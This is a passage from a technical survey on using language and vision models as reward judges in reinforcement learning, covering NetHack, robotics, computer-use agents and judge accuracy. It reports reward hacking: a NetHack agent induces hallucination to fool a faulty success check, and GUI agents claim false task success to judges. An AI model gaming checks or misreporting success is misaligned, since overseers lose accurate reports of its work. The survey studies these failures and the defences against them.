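| Ultimatum game | 91% / 67% | 90% / 67% | 100% |
| Two-player games | 61% / 19% | 88% / 54% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 90% / 50% | 80% / 33% | 84% |

In the two-player games, the agents were much more accurate than the judge's labels. A label counted as wrong if it included any incorrect outcome, while an agent only had to learn one correct outcome.

Ten people also each chose a negotiating style and labeled three examples. They rated the resulting agents 3.72 out of 5 for matching the style, compared with 1.56 for agents trained on the reversed labels. This is a weak baseline, though, because those agents were trained to do the opposite.

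The first two tasks each last one step and have so few cases that the researchers collected GPT-3's answers in advance and reused them. That isn't possible in a game with a huge number of situations. A yes-or-no reward also gives no credit for getting close, which makes long tasks harder to learn.

### Motif and the messages of NetHack

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) moved to a much larger game, NetHack, in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. Between 10% and 20% of its screens show a short message, such as "The door opens." These messages provided ready-made text for the judge.

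The judge, Llama 2 70B, compared two messages from games played by earlier agents and picked the better one, or neither. A small reward model then learned to predict these choices using the Bradley–Terry loss. Distilling the judge's feedback into a small model avoids the compute needed to run the judge for every reward.

The reward model reads only the current message, so an agent could collect the same reward over and over by repeating one event. To prevent this, Klissarov and colleagues adjusted the reward $r(m)$ for a message $m$:

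$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \frac{r(m)}{N(m)^{\beta}} \quad \text{if } r(m) \ge \epsilon, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $N(m)$ counts how often the message has appeared in the current game. If $\beta$ were 1, opening a third door would earn a third as much as opening the first. The threshold $\epsilon$ removes small rewards, which are more likely to come from the judge's mistakes.

An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher NetHack score than an agent trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. The score rewards going deeper and picking up gold, so the score-trained agent rushed down to monsters it was too weak to fight. The judge-trained agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. The judge also favoured events that tend to lead to discoveries, such as opening a door, so the agent was rewarded for them immediately.

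The judge had some help from the standard prompt, which mentioned the score, gold, monsters and going down the dungeon, and from the messages, which came from agents that had trained on the score. But a prompt with no hints about NetHack also worked well, though not as well, so much of the useful knowledge was already in Llama 2. People have written a lot about NetHack online, so an obscure or new game would be a harder test.

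On a task that gives a reward only for reaching the third dungeon level, agents trained on the task's own reward never succeeded, even with a standard bonus for novelty. Motif's agents often did, and their success rate rose as the judge grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters.

The judge's prompt also affected how the agents played. Compared with the prompt without hints, asking the judge to prefer agents that maximize their gold led to 106% more gold, asking it to prefer agents that engage in combat led to 150% more kills, and asking it to prefer agents that go down the dungeon led to 17% more descents.

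### How an agent hallucinated its goal

The hardest of the NetHack tasks pays the agent for finding the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. With the judge's reward added to the task's own, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time. When Klissarov and colleagues watched it play, however, they saw that it almost never left the first level. It had learned the following trick:

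1. It survives for thousands of turns until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse, which makes it hallucinate, so monsters now look like other characters from the game.
3. It finds a monster and refrains from attacking, even if the monster attacks.
4. If it survives long enough, the monster eventually looks like the oracle. The program that checks for success detects the oracle next to the agent and declares the task complete.

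The error was in the task's success check, which relied on what the agent saw. An agent trained on the task's reward alone never found the exploit. Adding the judge's reward, which was harmless by itself, gave the agent the survival skills it needed to exploit the faulty check. The researchers call this "misalignment by composition".

When they gave the judge a reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning, the agent went down the dungeon and found the real oracle. They attribute this to the new wording changing some of the judge's choices, which changed the reward model and led training to a different strategy. They did not identify which choices made the difference. The success check still had the same flaw, so the new prompt avoided the trick by luck. The rewording had no significant effect on the score task, so comparing the two prompts there would not have revealed the problem.

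Fixing the success check is more reliable. In a version of the task that counted success only when the agent was not hallucinating, Motif still performed well, but with a lower success rate.

### Judges that look at pictures

A judge that can see images needs no messages or hand-written descriptions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP, a model with one network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers and another that does the same for an image. CLIP's training makes the two lists similar when the sentence describes the image. The reward for each frame is the cosine of the angle between the sentence's list $g$ and the image's list $s$:

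$$R = \frac{g \cdot s}{\|g\| \, \|s\|}$$

CLIP is frozen and scores images against a standard stated in a sentence, though it doesn't write out a verdict as a prompted language model does. It also takes little enough compute to score every frame.

An image contains much that has nothing to do with the task, such as the background. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore tried adding a neutral sentence, such as "a humanoid robot", to go with the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling". With every list scaled to length 1, the reward becomes

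$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \left\| \alpha p + (1-\alpha) s - g \right\|^2$$

where $p$ is the point closest to $s$ on the line through the two sentences. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the plain cosine. Setting it to 1 keeps only the differences that lie along the line from the neutral description to the goal. Values in between usually matched the true goal better than either extreme.

With the plain cosine, a simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses with a 100% success rate, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, but never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. The researchers think CLIP couldn't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and the robot's round feet may have made it impossible to balance on one leg. One author judged success from videos, counting an attempt as successful if the robot held the pose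 for at least half of it.

Training worked better when the simulator's images looked more realistic. Kneeling succeeded 36% of the time with the original graphics, 91% with more natural textures, and 100% with a better camera angle as well. The size of the judge mattered even more. Of four CLIP models, only the largest could be used to train kneeling at all, although agreement with human labels had improved smoothly with size. A developer could not have predicted from that agreement how large the judge had to be for training to work.

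*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used larger models, Gemini-Pro and GPT-4V, which can take two images as input and write about them. The judge first describes how well each image meets the goal, then uses that description to pick one or declare no difference. A reward model learns from these choices while the agent trains. The method keeps drawing new pairs from the agent's recent experience, much as Christiano and colleagues kept sending new clips to people, so the reward model's training data is less stale.

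One study tested its method on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, folding a cloth and moving a glass of water without spilling it. The method beat CLIP on every task. It also beat a version in which the same judge scored each image from 0 to 1. On six tasks it did at least as well as training on choices from the simulator's true reward. It did better on one of these, sweeping a cube into a hole, possibly because the simulator's hand-written reward also gives credit for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary.

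He and colleagues found the reverse with text, where judges were more accurate when scoring than when choosing. The drawer task suggests a reason. Most early images show a closed drawer and should probably score 0, so the reward model in the scoring version learned to always predict 0. When comparing two images, a judge can still detect that one drawer is slightly further open, though it made more mistakes and declared more ties when the images showed similar progress.

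The method needed some manual help. Wang, Sun and colleagues made the robot arm invisible in three tasks so that the judge would base its choices on the object, and they switched to GPT-4V for the cloth because Gemini-Pro judged it poorly. The judge also compared only single images, which can show where an object is but not how it got there.

The same judge can label recordings made in advance. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*, a 2024 follow-up, trains a reward model on the judge's choices between images in an existing dataset, then trains a policy on that dataset.

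### Making use of unreliable labels

A judge's mistakes can do more damage in these settings than when judging a single summary, because a wrong reward early can send the agent away from the goal. *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measured these mistakes in a grid of rooms where an agent must reach a target, sometimes by finding keys to locked doors. The judge read descriptions of two consecutive situations and decided whether the agent had made progress.

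| Judge | No locked door | One locked door | Two locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 69% | 54% | 58% |
| Mixtral | 76% | 65% | 60% |
| Llama-3 70B | 93% | 89% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 98% | 99% |

With one answer per pair, labels from the two weaker judges failed to train an agent in either of the harder versions. Lin and colleagues made two changes. They asked the judge the same question several times, and they rewarded the change in a situation's score $\sigma$ instead of the score itself:

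$$r_t = \sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1})$$

As with soft labels, the gap between the two scores widens as the judge prefers the later situation more often. Four votes out of five give a reward of about 1.39. An even split gives 0, so the agent is neither rewarded nor penalized when the judge shows no consistent preference. Because the reward is the change in score, an agent also can't keep collecting it by standing still in a high-scoring situation.

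In a simulation with labels that were only 60% accurate, ten answers per pair raised the agent's return from zero to nearly the best possible. This setup favors the method because the researchers added errors at random, whereas a real judge may give the same wrong answer ten times. In a more realistic test with Mixtral as the judge, five answers per pair produced better agents than one answer did in all four environments where the researchers compared them.

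Repeating a question can't correct a judge that applies the wrong standard. In a task where a one-legged robot must hop forward without falling, the prompt asked judges to compare the robot's speed at two moments. Feedback from the weaker judges favored ever-higher speed, and their agents did worse with the new reward than with the ordinary one.

### Robots since 2025

Robot motion remains hard for newer vision models to judge. *Preference VLM* (2025) argues that CLIP-style rewards are often too coarse for handling objects and need fine-tuning on human feedback. *RoboReward* (2026) found that current vision-language models perform far worse when rewarding robot tasks than they do on text and images.

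*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge less directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a reward function as code, and a simulated robot trains on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro then describes what is wrong in videos of the trained robot, such as dragging hind legs, and Claude revises the code. The judge runs once per trained policy instead of once per frame, and its written criticism carries far more information than a 0 or 1. A trotting gait learned this way also worked on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2.

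On three of the harder gaits, accuracy averaged 51% with the full method, 11% when the system couldn't consult its earlier attempts, and 2% when it also had no video feedback.

Sadikoglu and colleagues included a comparison with LAPP, which learns a reward from a language model's preferences between records of a robot's movements. They removed the hand-written reward that normally accompanies the learned one, so LAPP relied on those preferences alone. They measured each gait from the simulator's data and had three other vision models rate it from 1 to 5.

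| Gait | LAPP: measured accuracy | LAPP: rating | ROOT: measured accuracy | ROOT: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 0% | 3.94 | 87% | 4.67 |
| Pace | 7% | 4.17 | 78% | 4.50 |
| Canter | 71% | 3.22 | 71% | 3.61 |
| Sideways crab crawl | 31% | 3.39 | 48% | 4.44 |
| Spider creep | 54% | 3.89 | 36% | 3.89 |

LAPP was among the best methods on two gaits and nearly useless on two others, so a judge's preferences alone were an unreliable reward. The ratings were also unreliable, since LAPP's pace got 4.17 out of 5 despite being almost completely wrong by the simulator's measure. Measured accuracy is an incomplete guide too. People preferred ROOT's gaits to the other methods' in 51% to 63% of comparisons, including on the spider creep, where ROOT measured worse than LAPP. The judge's errors resemble CLIP's trouble with crossed arms in 2023. In both cases, the judge recognized the general behaviour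 but missed how the limbs were arranged.

### Agents that use computers

Agents that operate phones and computers are now a major use for visual judges. Early tests such as OSWorld checked success with scripts, as *CUARewardBench* (2025) describes. A script can confirm that a file exists, but someone has to write a new one for every task. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) uses a judge in its training system for this reason. The system rewards each attempt with a 1 or a 0, the same kind of yes-or-no reward that Kwon and colleagues used on much shorter tasks.

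A judge that can read screenshots does not need a hand-written description of what happened, but the developer still has to decide which screenshots to show it. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this choice on 931 attempts at phone tasks. A simple judge that saw 48 evenly spaced screenshots from each attempt reached 90.9% accuracy with Gemini 3 Flash. Showing only the last screenshot lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7 points, depending on the model. More elaborate methods did no better overall, and some used five or six times as many tokens. For comparison, two human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences.

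When Wang, Gu and colleagues used judges to provide the reward in training, more accurate judges produced better agents. Results with rubrics in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* were mixed. The difference may be that whether a task succeeded has a fairly definite answer, so a judge's accuracy on that question better reflects its usefulness for training.

Longer and more varied tasks are harder to judge. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 attempts across websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu, some of them 100 steps long. On 284 hard cases, the best judge scored below 70% and the average judge 52%, about the same as flipping a coin. Human annotators had disagreed on most of these cases, so the scores don't measure how well judges do on typical tasks.

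The judges' most common error was to accept a false success, in which the agent claims to have finished a task that it hasn't. They relied more on the agent's own account than on the screen. This is a serious flaw in a reward, because the agent can raise its reward by claiming success. In the phone study, however, only one of the two models whose failures the researchers examined was too lenient, and the other was too strict.

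Sun and colleagues found that the most reliable judges, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were too expensive for the millions of verdicts that training can require. They fine-tuned two smaller judges that came closest to that reliability at a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the cost. The training labels required no new human annotation.

Other recent work changes how the judge examines a long attempt. *AgentHorizon* (2026) compares judges that receive the whole history with judges that use tools to search it for relevant parts. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), the judge decides at every step which subgoal the agent is working on and whether it is making progress. This would give partial credit to an attempt that nearly succeeds.

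*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several defences against false successes. ZeroGUI asks the judge several times and accepts a success only if all the answers agree. ProRe sends a second agent into the live system to look for evidence, such as an appointment in the calendar. SmartSnap trains the agent to collect proof of its own success, so the judge has fewer screenshots to read. A unanimous vote is the easiest of these to add to a frozen judge, but it can't catch an error if the judge misreads the same screenshot every time. Checking the live system can help in that case because it can produce evidence that the original screenshots lacked.

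## What changes when the judge is never retrained

With a frozen judge, a developer can skip building a reward model and change the standard by editing the prompt. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, treats prompts, rubrics and the rules for combining scores as part of the reward, and recommends recording every version. Rewriting one sentence of the prompt creates a new reward, so scores from before and after the edit aren't comparable.

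If the prompt also stays the same, the policy trains against a fixed target. A developer can compare two training runs on the same scale, or use the same judge to train a new policy next year. A reward model that learns alongside one policy may be useless for training another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated runner called HalfCheetah together with its reward model, then used the finished reward model to train new runners from scratch. The longer the first runner trained between rounds of labeling, the better it ran and the worse the new runners did. After this longer training, most of the comparisons were between two good runs, so the reward model had probably learned little about telling a terrible run from a bad one.

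The last argument for freezing the judge is that a large general-purpose model has been trained on far more topics than any set of preference labels covers. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong judges that reason before answering handle unfamiliar outputs better than ordinary reward models do, even when the judges get no extra training.

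### Why reward models go stale

It is tempting to think that a reward model goes stale because it had too few labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that it can happen even with unlimited labels. Call the starting policy $\pi_1$ and the policy at a later step $\pi_i$. Training finds the reward-model weights that best fit people's choices between the starting policy's responses:

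$$\theta^{\circ} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[\text{loss}(\theta)]$$

But the later policy needs a reward model that fits people's choices between its own responses:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}[\text{loss}(\theta)]$$

The two would be the same if the reward model could reproduce human preferences exactly. In practice it can only approximate them, and the best approximation depends on which responses it has to score.

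Suppose people like summaries more as they grow to 40 words and less after that, but the reward model can only learn a straight line relating length to reward. The starting policy writes between 10 and 30 words, so the best-fitting line slopes upward and correctly ranks nearly every pair the labelers saw. Training on this reward pushes the policy to 60 words, where the predicted reward is still rising but people's approval is falling. A million more labels on the original summaries would make the estimated slope more precise, but the model would still be a straight line. A neural network can learn a curve, but if the labels include hardly any long summaries, it has almost no data showing where approval starts to fall.

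### Whether a frozen judge escapes

Lee and colleagues proposed direct scoring partly to avoid staleness. Under a strict definition it does, because nobody fitted the judge to the starting policy's summaries, so it can't become outdated the way the straight line did. But the judge's accuracy can still fall during training if the policy starts writing text that is harder for it to assess, and the resulting wrong rewards harm the policy as much as those caused by staleness.

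Few researchers have measured this during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, did so with maths problems, where an answer key shows which verdicts are wrong. A small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps while a judge with 27 billion parameters estimated the chance that each answer was correct. A judge is **calibrated** if about 80% of the answers to which it gives an 80% chance really are correct. Over 25,600 of the policy's answers, the plain prompted judge's probabilities were off by about 14 percentage points on average. A version of the same model with a specially trained output layer was off by about 7. (The researchers had already adjusted both judges' probabilities using about a thousand labeled answers from other models.)

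The gap between the second judge's rewards and the truth stayed stable over the run, which is encouraging, but the run lasted only 100 steps and the researchers' own company built the judge. The judge overrated answers to hard problems. On 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed, it gave the policy's answers an average 28% chance of being correct, when only 17% were. Policies trained on those problems scored 74.1% on a separate maths test when rewarded by this judge and 75.3% when rewarded using the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance.

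### How judges age as models improve

A judge can also outlast the generation of models it was first used on. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with olympiad-style maths problems, using answers from older, weaker models, such as Gemma 2 9B, and newer, stronger ones, such as Llama 3.3 70B. Each test pair had a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. A judge got credit only if it picked the correct answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

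The researchers fine-tuned three judges on 70,000 pairs of either older or newer answers, and also tested the same models as frozen judges, without fine-tuning. The table shows results for their combined training method, in which a judge both imitates good verdicts and learns from pairs of good and bad ones.

| Judge | Frozen: older / newer answers | Fine-tuned on older: older / newer answers | Fine-tuned on newer: newer answers |
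|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% / 27.8% | 58.5% / 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8% / 29.1% | 56.7% / 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8% / 38.0% | 71.4% / 65.2% | 71.1% |

Every fine-tuned judge lost accuracy on newer models' answers, but the frozen judges lost almost exactly as much. Averaged over all three training recipes, the fine-tuned judges dropped 3.6 points and the frozen ones 3.5. Singh and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned judges need up-to-date training data to handle newer answers, but old training data probably doesn't explain most of the drop. Newer answers seem to be harder to judge, perhaps because stronger models make subtler mistakes, and freezing a judge doesn't protect against that.

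Fine-tuned judges can recover lost accuracy through retraining. Retraining on newer answers raised accuracy on them in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and left accuracy on older answers about the same. On a second test, with multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, accuracy dropped by less than two points for both frozen and fine-tuned judges, and retraining raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.4 points.

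The table shows another weakness of small frozen judges. Even with outdated training, each fine-tuned judge was far more accurate on newer answers than its frozen counterpart, which in Llama's case barely beat guessing. Two things limit how far this result applies to other tasks. First, labels for maths problems are very easy to produce because the answers are known, whereas a summary has no answer key. Second, the fine-tuned judges had been trained on similar problems. They scored up to 10 points lower on new problems than on ones from their training set. Frozen judges can't have this drop, but the fine-tuned judges still scored well above them.

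Singh and colleagues also tried an update that takes less compute, in which a judge trained on older answers gets one more round of training on newer ones. They report that this nearly removes the advantage of retraining from scratch, but their accuracy figures don't support that. On newer answers, the updated judges for the three models scored 37.2%, 54.8% and 66.1%, while judges trained from scratch on newer answers by the same method scored 40.9%, 59.2% and 69.7%. For two of the three models, the extra round barely changed accuracy on newer answers.

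### Mistakes that more labels repeat

The main argument against freezing is that a judge's errors are systematic. Suppose people prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time, but the judge prefers it only 40% of the time. A developer who counts the judge's verdicts will estimate the preference for short answers at about 0.40. The standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move the estimate, is

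$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is 0.4 and $n$ is the number of labels. With 100 labels it is about 0.05, so one half lies two standard errors away, and the estimate will occasionally land on the right side of it by luck. With 10,000 labels the standard error is about 0.005, and one half is twenty standard errors away. The developer is now almost certain of the wrong answer.

Human labels in this example are just as noisy, but the noise centres on the right value. A hundred of them would put the estimate above one half about 97% of the time. The average squared error makes the comparison starker:

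$$\text{judge: } 0.2^2 + \frac{0.24}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{people: } \frac{0.24}{n}$$

However many labels the judge produces, its error never falls below 0.04. Six human labels are enough to reach that level.

Training then magnifies the mistake. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the judge's verdicts would score the shorter answer about 0.41 lower than the longer one, when it should score it 0.41 higher. With a KL penalty of 0.1 and two answers that start out equally likely, the optimal policy would produce the longer answer about 58 times as often as the shorter one, whereas with people's labels it would favor the shorter answer by the same ratio.

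Human labelers can share a bias too, as the copied summaries in Ziegler and colleagues' project suggest, but a pool of them usually has more varied habits than one judge. A second judge helps only to the extent that its biases differ from the first one's. A developer who knows about the length bias can mention length in the prompt, but discovering the bias requires some human labels for comparison. Lee and colleagues warn that training on a model's verdicts can amplify its biases, and hold that labels from carefully trained experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

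### What it costs to run

A frozen judge needs no further training, but it can take much more computation to run than a reward model. A language model uses roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it processes or generates. To score a post and summary totaling 500 tokens, a reward model with 7 billion parameters processes them once, using about 7 trillion operations. A judge with 70 billion parameters might also process 300 tokens of instructions and generate a 200-token explanation, using about 140 trillion operations, or twenty times as many. If it checks seven or eight criteria in separate calls, the ratio rises to about 150. The explanation is also slow to produce because the judge generates it one token at a time.

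Most of that gap comes from the judge's size. A judge with 7 billion parameters that gives its score without an explanation would need only about 1.6 times as much computing as the reward model, but small judges are less accurate.

When the judge scores directly, every training run also adds a new scoring cost. At the GPT-4 prices that Lee and colleagues used, scoring a million summaries would cost around $30,000, compared with $3,900 for labeling a dataset the size of OpenAI's. A reward model trained on those labels could be used for several runs, at least until it became stale.

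In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, the judge needed its own graphics card, as large as the one used to train the policy, even though it generated no text and only processed each answer twice, with the options in both orders. Scoring with the answer key required no graphics card.

Using fewer judge calls can give worse results. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) tested judges on picking the best of several responses. Comparing every pair looked promising in some subjects, but scoring each response once, which takes fewer calls, did much worse. As a compromise, Xu and colleagues suggest letting a reward model score most responses and calling the judge only when the reward model is uncertain.

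### Keeping a reward model up to date

The usual fix for a stale reward model is to retrain it on newly labeled outputs. This is cheaper when a judge labels them instead of people, but Lee and colleagues still considered it too slow.

Ackermann and colleagues retrain without any new labels. They reuse the old pairs but give more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to write. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the weight is

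$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

If the policy has become twice as likely to write each of the two summaries, the pair counts four times as much. Recomputing these weights after every update would take too much compute, so the method retrains the reward model at intervals. On Reddit summaries and a chatbot task, it produced better policies than the standard method.

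Reweighting can only use existing labeled pairs. In the straight-line example, a few labeled summaries of 45 words would get large weights and pull the line down. If the longest labeled summary has 30 words, no weighting can show that people dislike summaries of 60 words. The fit also becomes noisy when a handful of pairs have most of the total weight. Ackermann and colleagues describe a standard remedy, raising the weights to a power below 1. This makes the weights more even but adds some bias.

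### Training the judge and the policy together

Another approach is to train the judge alongside the policy. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes several recent methods that do this, including one that feeds the policy's internal activations to the reward model so that the reward model can adapt with little compute.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, go furthest and use one model for both jobs. It trains on a mixture of three kinds of data. Maths and coding problems come with a way to check the answer. Preference data teach the model to judge, by having it score several responses and comparing its ranking with the known one:

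$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Four responses make six pairs, so a ranking with one pair in the wrong order gets $(5-1)/6$, or 0.67. For open-ended requests, which have no answer to check, the model writes eight responses, scores them itself, and uses the scores as rewards. It starts on these requests only after 100 steps on the other two kinds, so that it already has some skill at judging.

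Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, Lu and colleagues compared this with training against a separate, fixed reward model that also writes out its scores.

| Test | Fixed reward model | One model for both |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 12.1 | 16.5 |
| Judging (RewardBench) | 83.6 | 85.2 |

The 85.2 in the last row comes from a different model, which trained without open-ended requests, so it never scored its own responses. It reached only 31.4 on AlpacaEval. The result shows that solving maths problems during training can improve a judge, but not that judging its own work does. The gains also varied by model. With Qwen3-8B, the combined method was better at following instructions (39.3 against 36.8) but no better at maths. With the standard version of Llama 3.1 8B, training became unstable and performance collapsed, so the researchers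 switched to a version with more training in reasoning.

Without human preference data, the model scored 62.4 on RewardBench, not far above its score of 57.2 before training. A judge that learns alongside the policy therefore still needs labels, which a frozen judge was meant to avoid. Lu and colleagues also compared their method only with reward models they had trained themselves, so their results don't show how it would perform against a strong frozen judge.

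### A critic that trains against the policy

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy and a critic against each other. In one experiment, the policy writes a short biography and the critic names one claim in it that is probably wrong. An external program checks that claim against Wikipedia. The critic earns the reward if the claim is wrong, and otherwise the policy does. Both models then train on the results, so the critic keeps targeting the errors the policy currently makes.

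Checking one suspicious fact also required far fewer checks than a method that verified every fact, about 77,000 compared with 439,000 for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B. The share of correct facts was slightly higher, at 88.9% compared with 86.7%.

Wu and colleagues repeated some experiments with a frozen critic, which makes theirs one of the few direct tests of freezing. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies by the smaller Qwen3-4B:

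| Critic | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained against the policy | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The policy trained with the frozen critic had a higher share of correct facts than the one trained with the updated critic, but only because it wrote less. It cut its wrong facts by two-thirds and lost some correct ones, whereas the policy with the updated critic added correct facts. The frozen critic's objections also soon became less useful. About 81% of the facts it flagged at that point were true, compared with about 60% for the updated critic.

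In a second experiment, the policy wrote computer programs and the critic proposed test cases to break them. The share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's stayed above 39%. The drop could be partly because the policy improved and left fewer bugs to find. But Wu and colleagues also noticed that the frozen critic's tests had become small variations on earlier ones, which the policy could pass without fixing its bugs. The effect on the finished policies was modest. On HumanEval, a standard test of 164 programming problems, the policy scored 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of two problems.

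The arrangement depends on the external check. When the researchers replaced its results with random ones, the policy ended up slightly worse than the starting model. A program can look up a birth date on Wikipedia or run a test, but it can't check whether a summary captures how nervous someone is about a first date. For tasks like that, a critic trained this way would have nothing reliable to learn from.

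### Small additions to a frozen model

A developer can also leave a judge's original weights alone and train a small add-on. The most common kind is a **LoRA adapter** (short for low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. The rank $r$ sets their smaller dimension, and $\alpha$ scales their effect. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 128 has about a million weights to train, compared with nearly 17 million in the full matrix.

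*EnGRICH* (2026) uses adapters of this size to train a judge on critiques written by people. Of two smaller adapters, one writes rubrics and the other checks critiques. In one version, the judge and the rubric writer learn while the checker stays fixed and provides a steady target.

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a similar idea, a small trained output layer. It halved the calibration error compared with a plain judge using the same underlying model and prompt. It was also better at finding the first wrong step in a solution, scoring 0.77 against the plain judge's 0.68, where 1 is perfect. The layer was trained on general decision-making rather than examples of good and bad answers, so these gains didn't require a large set of preference labels.

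A judge with an adapter trained on such labels is a fine-tuned judge, and it can become outdated like any other. But the adapter leaves the original model's weights unchanged. If the adapter becomes outdated, the developer can train a new one, or switch it off and return to the original frozen judge.

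## How often the judge is right

A developer can test a judge before training anything by running it on a fixed set of responses that people have already judged. This takes few resources, but the score depends heavily on the measure used and on how hard the responses are to judge.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure for pairs of responses is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the response people preferred. A judge that guesses at random would score 50%, or about a third if a tie is also a possible answer.

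Accuracy can look high by luck when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose people mark 90% of answers as correct, and a judge also approves 90% of them, but at random. The two will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A judge that agreed with people 85% of the time on this set would have a kappa of only 0.17. On balanced pairs, where the expected chance agreement is 50%, the same judge accuracy of 85% would give a kappa of 0.70.

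Marks on a scale need a correlation instead. Pearson's $r$ measures how closely the judge's marks and people's marks follow a straight line. Spearman's $\rho$ does the same with ranks in place of marks. Kendall's $\tau$, which Lu and colleagues used to train their judge, is based on how many pairs the judge orders correctly. All three equal 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random marks. Marking everything two points too low doesn't change any of them. This is reasonable for training on groups of responses, because a constant error cancels out within each group.

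Developers usually compare a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. This comparison is useful, but a judge can score higher than people do. If every pair has a right answer and each labeler independently finds it 80% of the time, two labelers will agree on 68% of pairs (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%). A perfect judge would agree with any one labeler on 80% of pairs, and with the majority of three on about 90%. So a judge that agrees with people more than they agree with each other may still be far from perfect. It may also have reached its score by sharing the labelers' biases, such as the preference for copied sentences in Ziegler and colleagues' project.

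Both situations occur in an audit by Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. On PandaLM, a set of general questions, annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.920 and the best judge reached 0.753, so it had plenty of room to improve. On Judge's Verdict, a set of technical questions, annotators agreed less, at 0.562, and the best judge exceeded that with 0.620.

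### From MT-Bench to current tests

The usual claim that judges agree with people about 80% of the time comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions across eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay. One asks for a travel post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. They also built Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. On about 3,000 expert votes and 3,000 votes from the website, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, roughly as often as people agreed with each other. Lee and colleagues found a similar rate, 78%, for summaries the same year.

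GPT-4 did much worse at marking maths. In 20 trials with ten maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times. In one case it could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it. Asking it to reason first cut the failures to six, and giving it a reference solution cut them to three.

Later tests include harder pairs. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a range of judges on four of these tests. JudgeBench has 620 difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a good and a bad response. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle differences in content, and PPE has 16,038 preference pairs in many languages.

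| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
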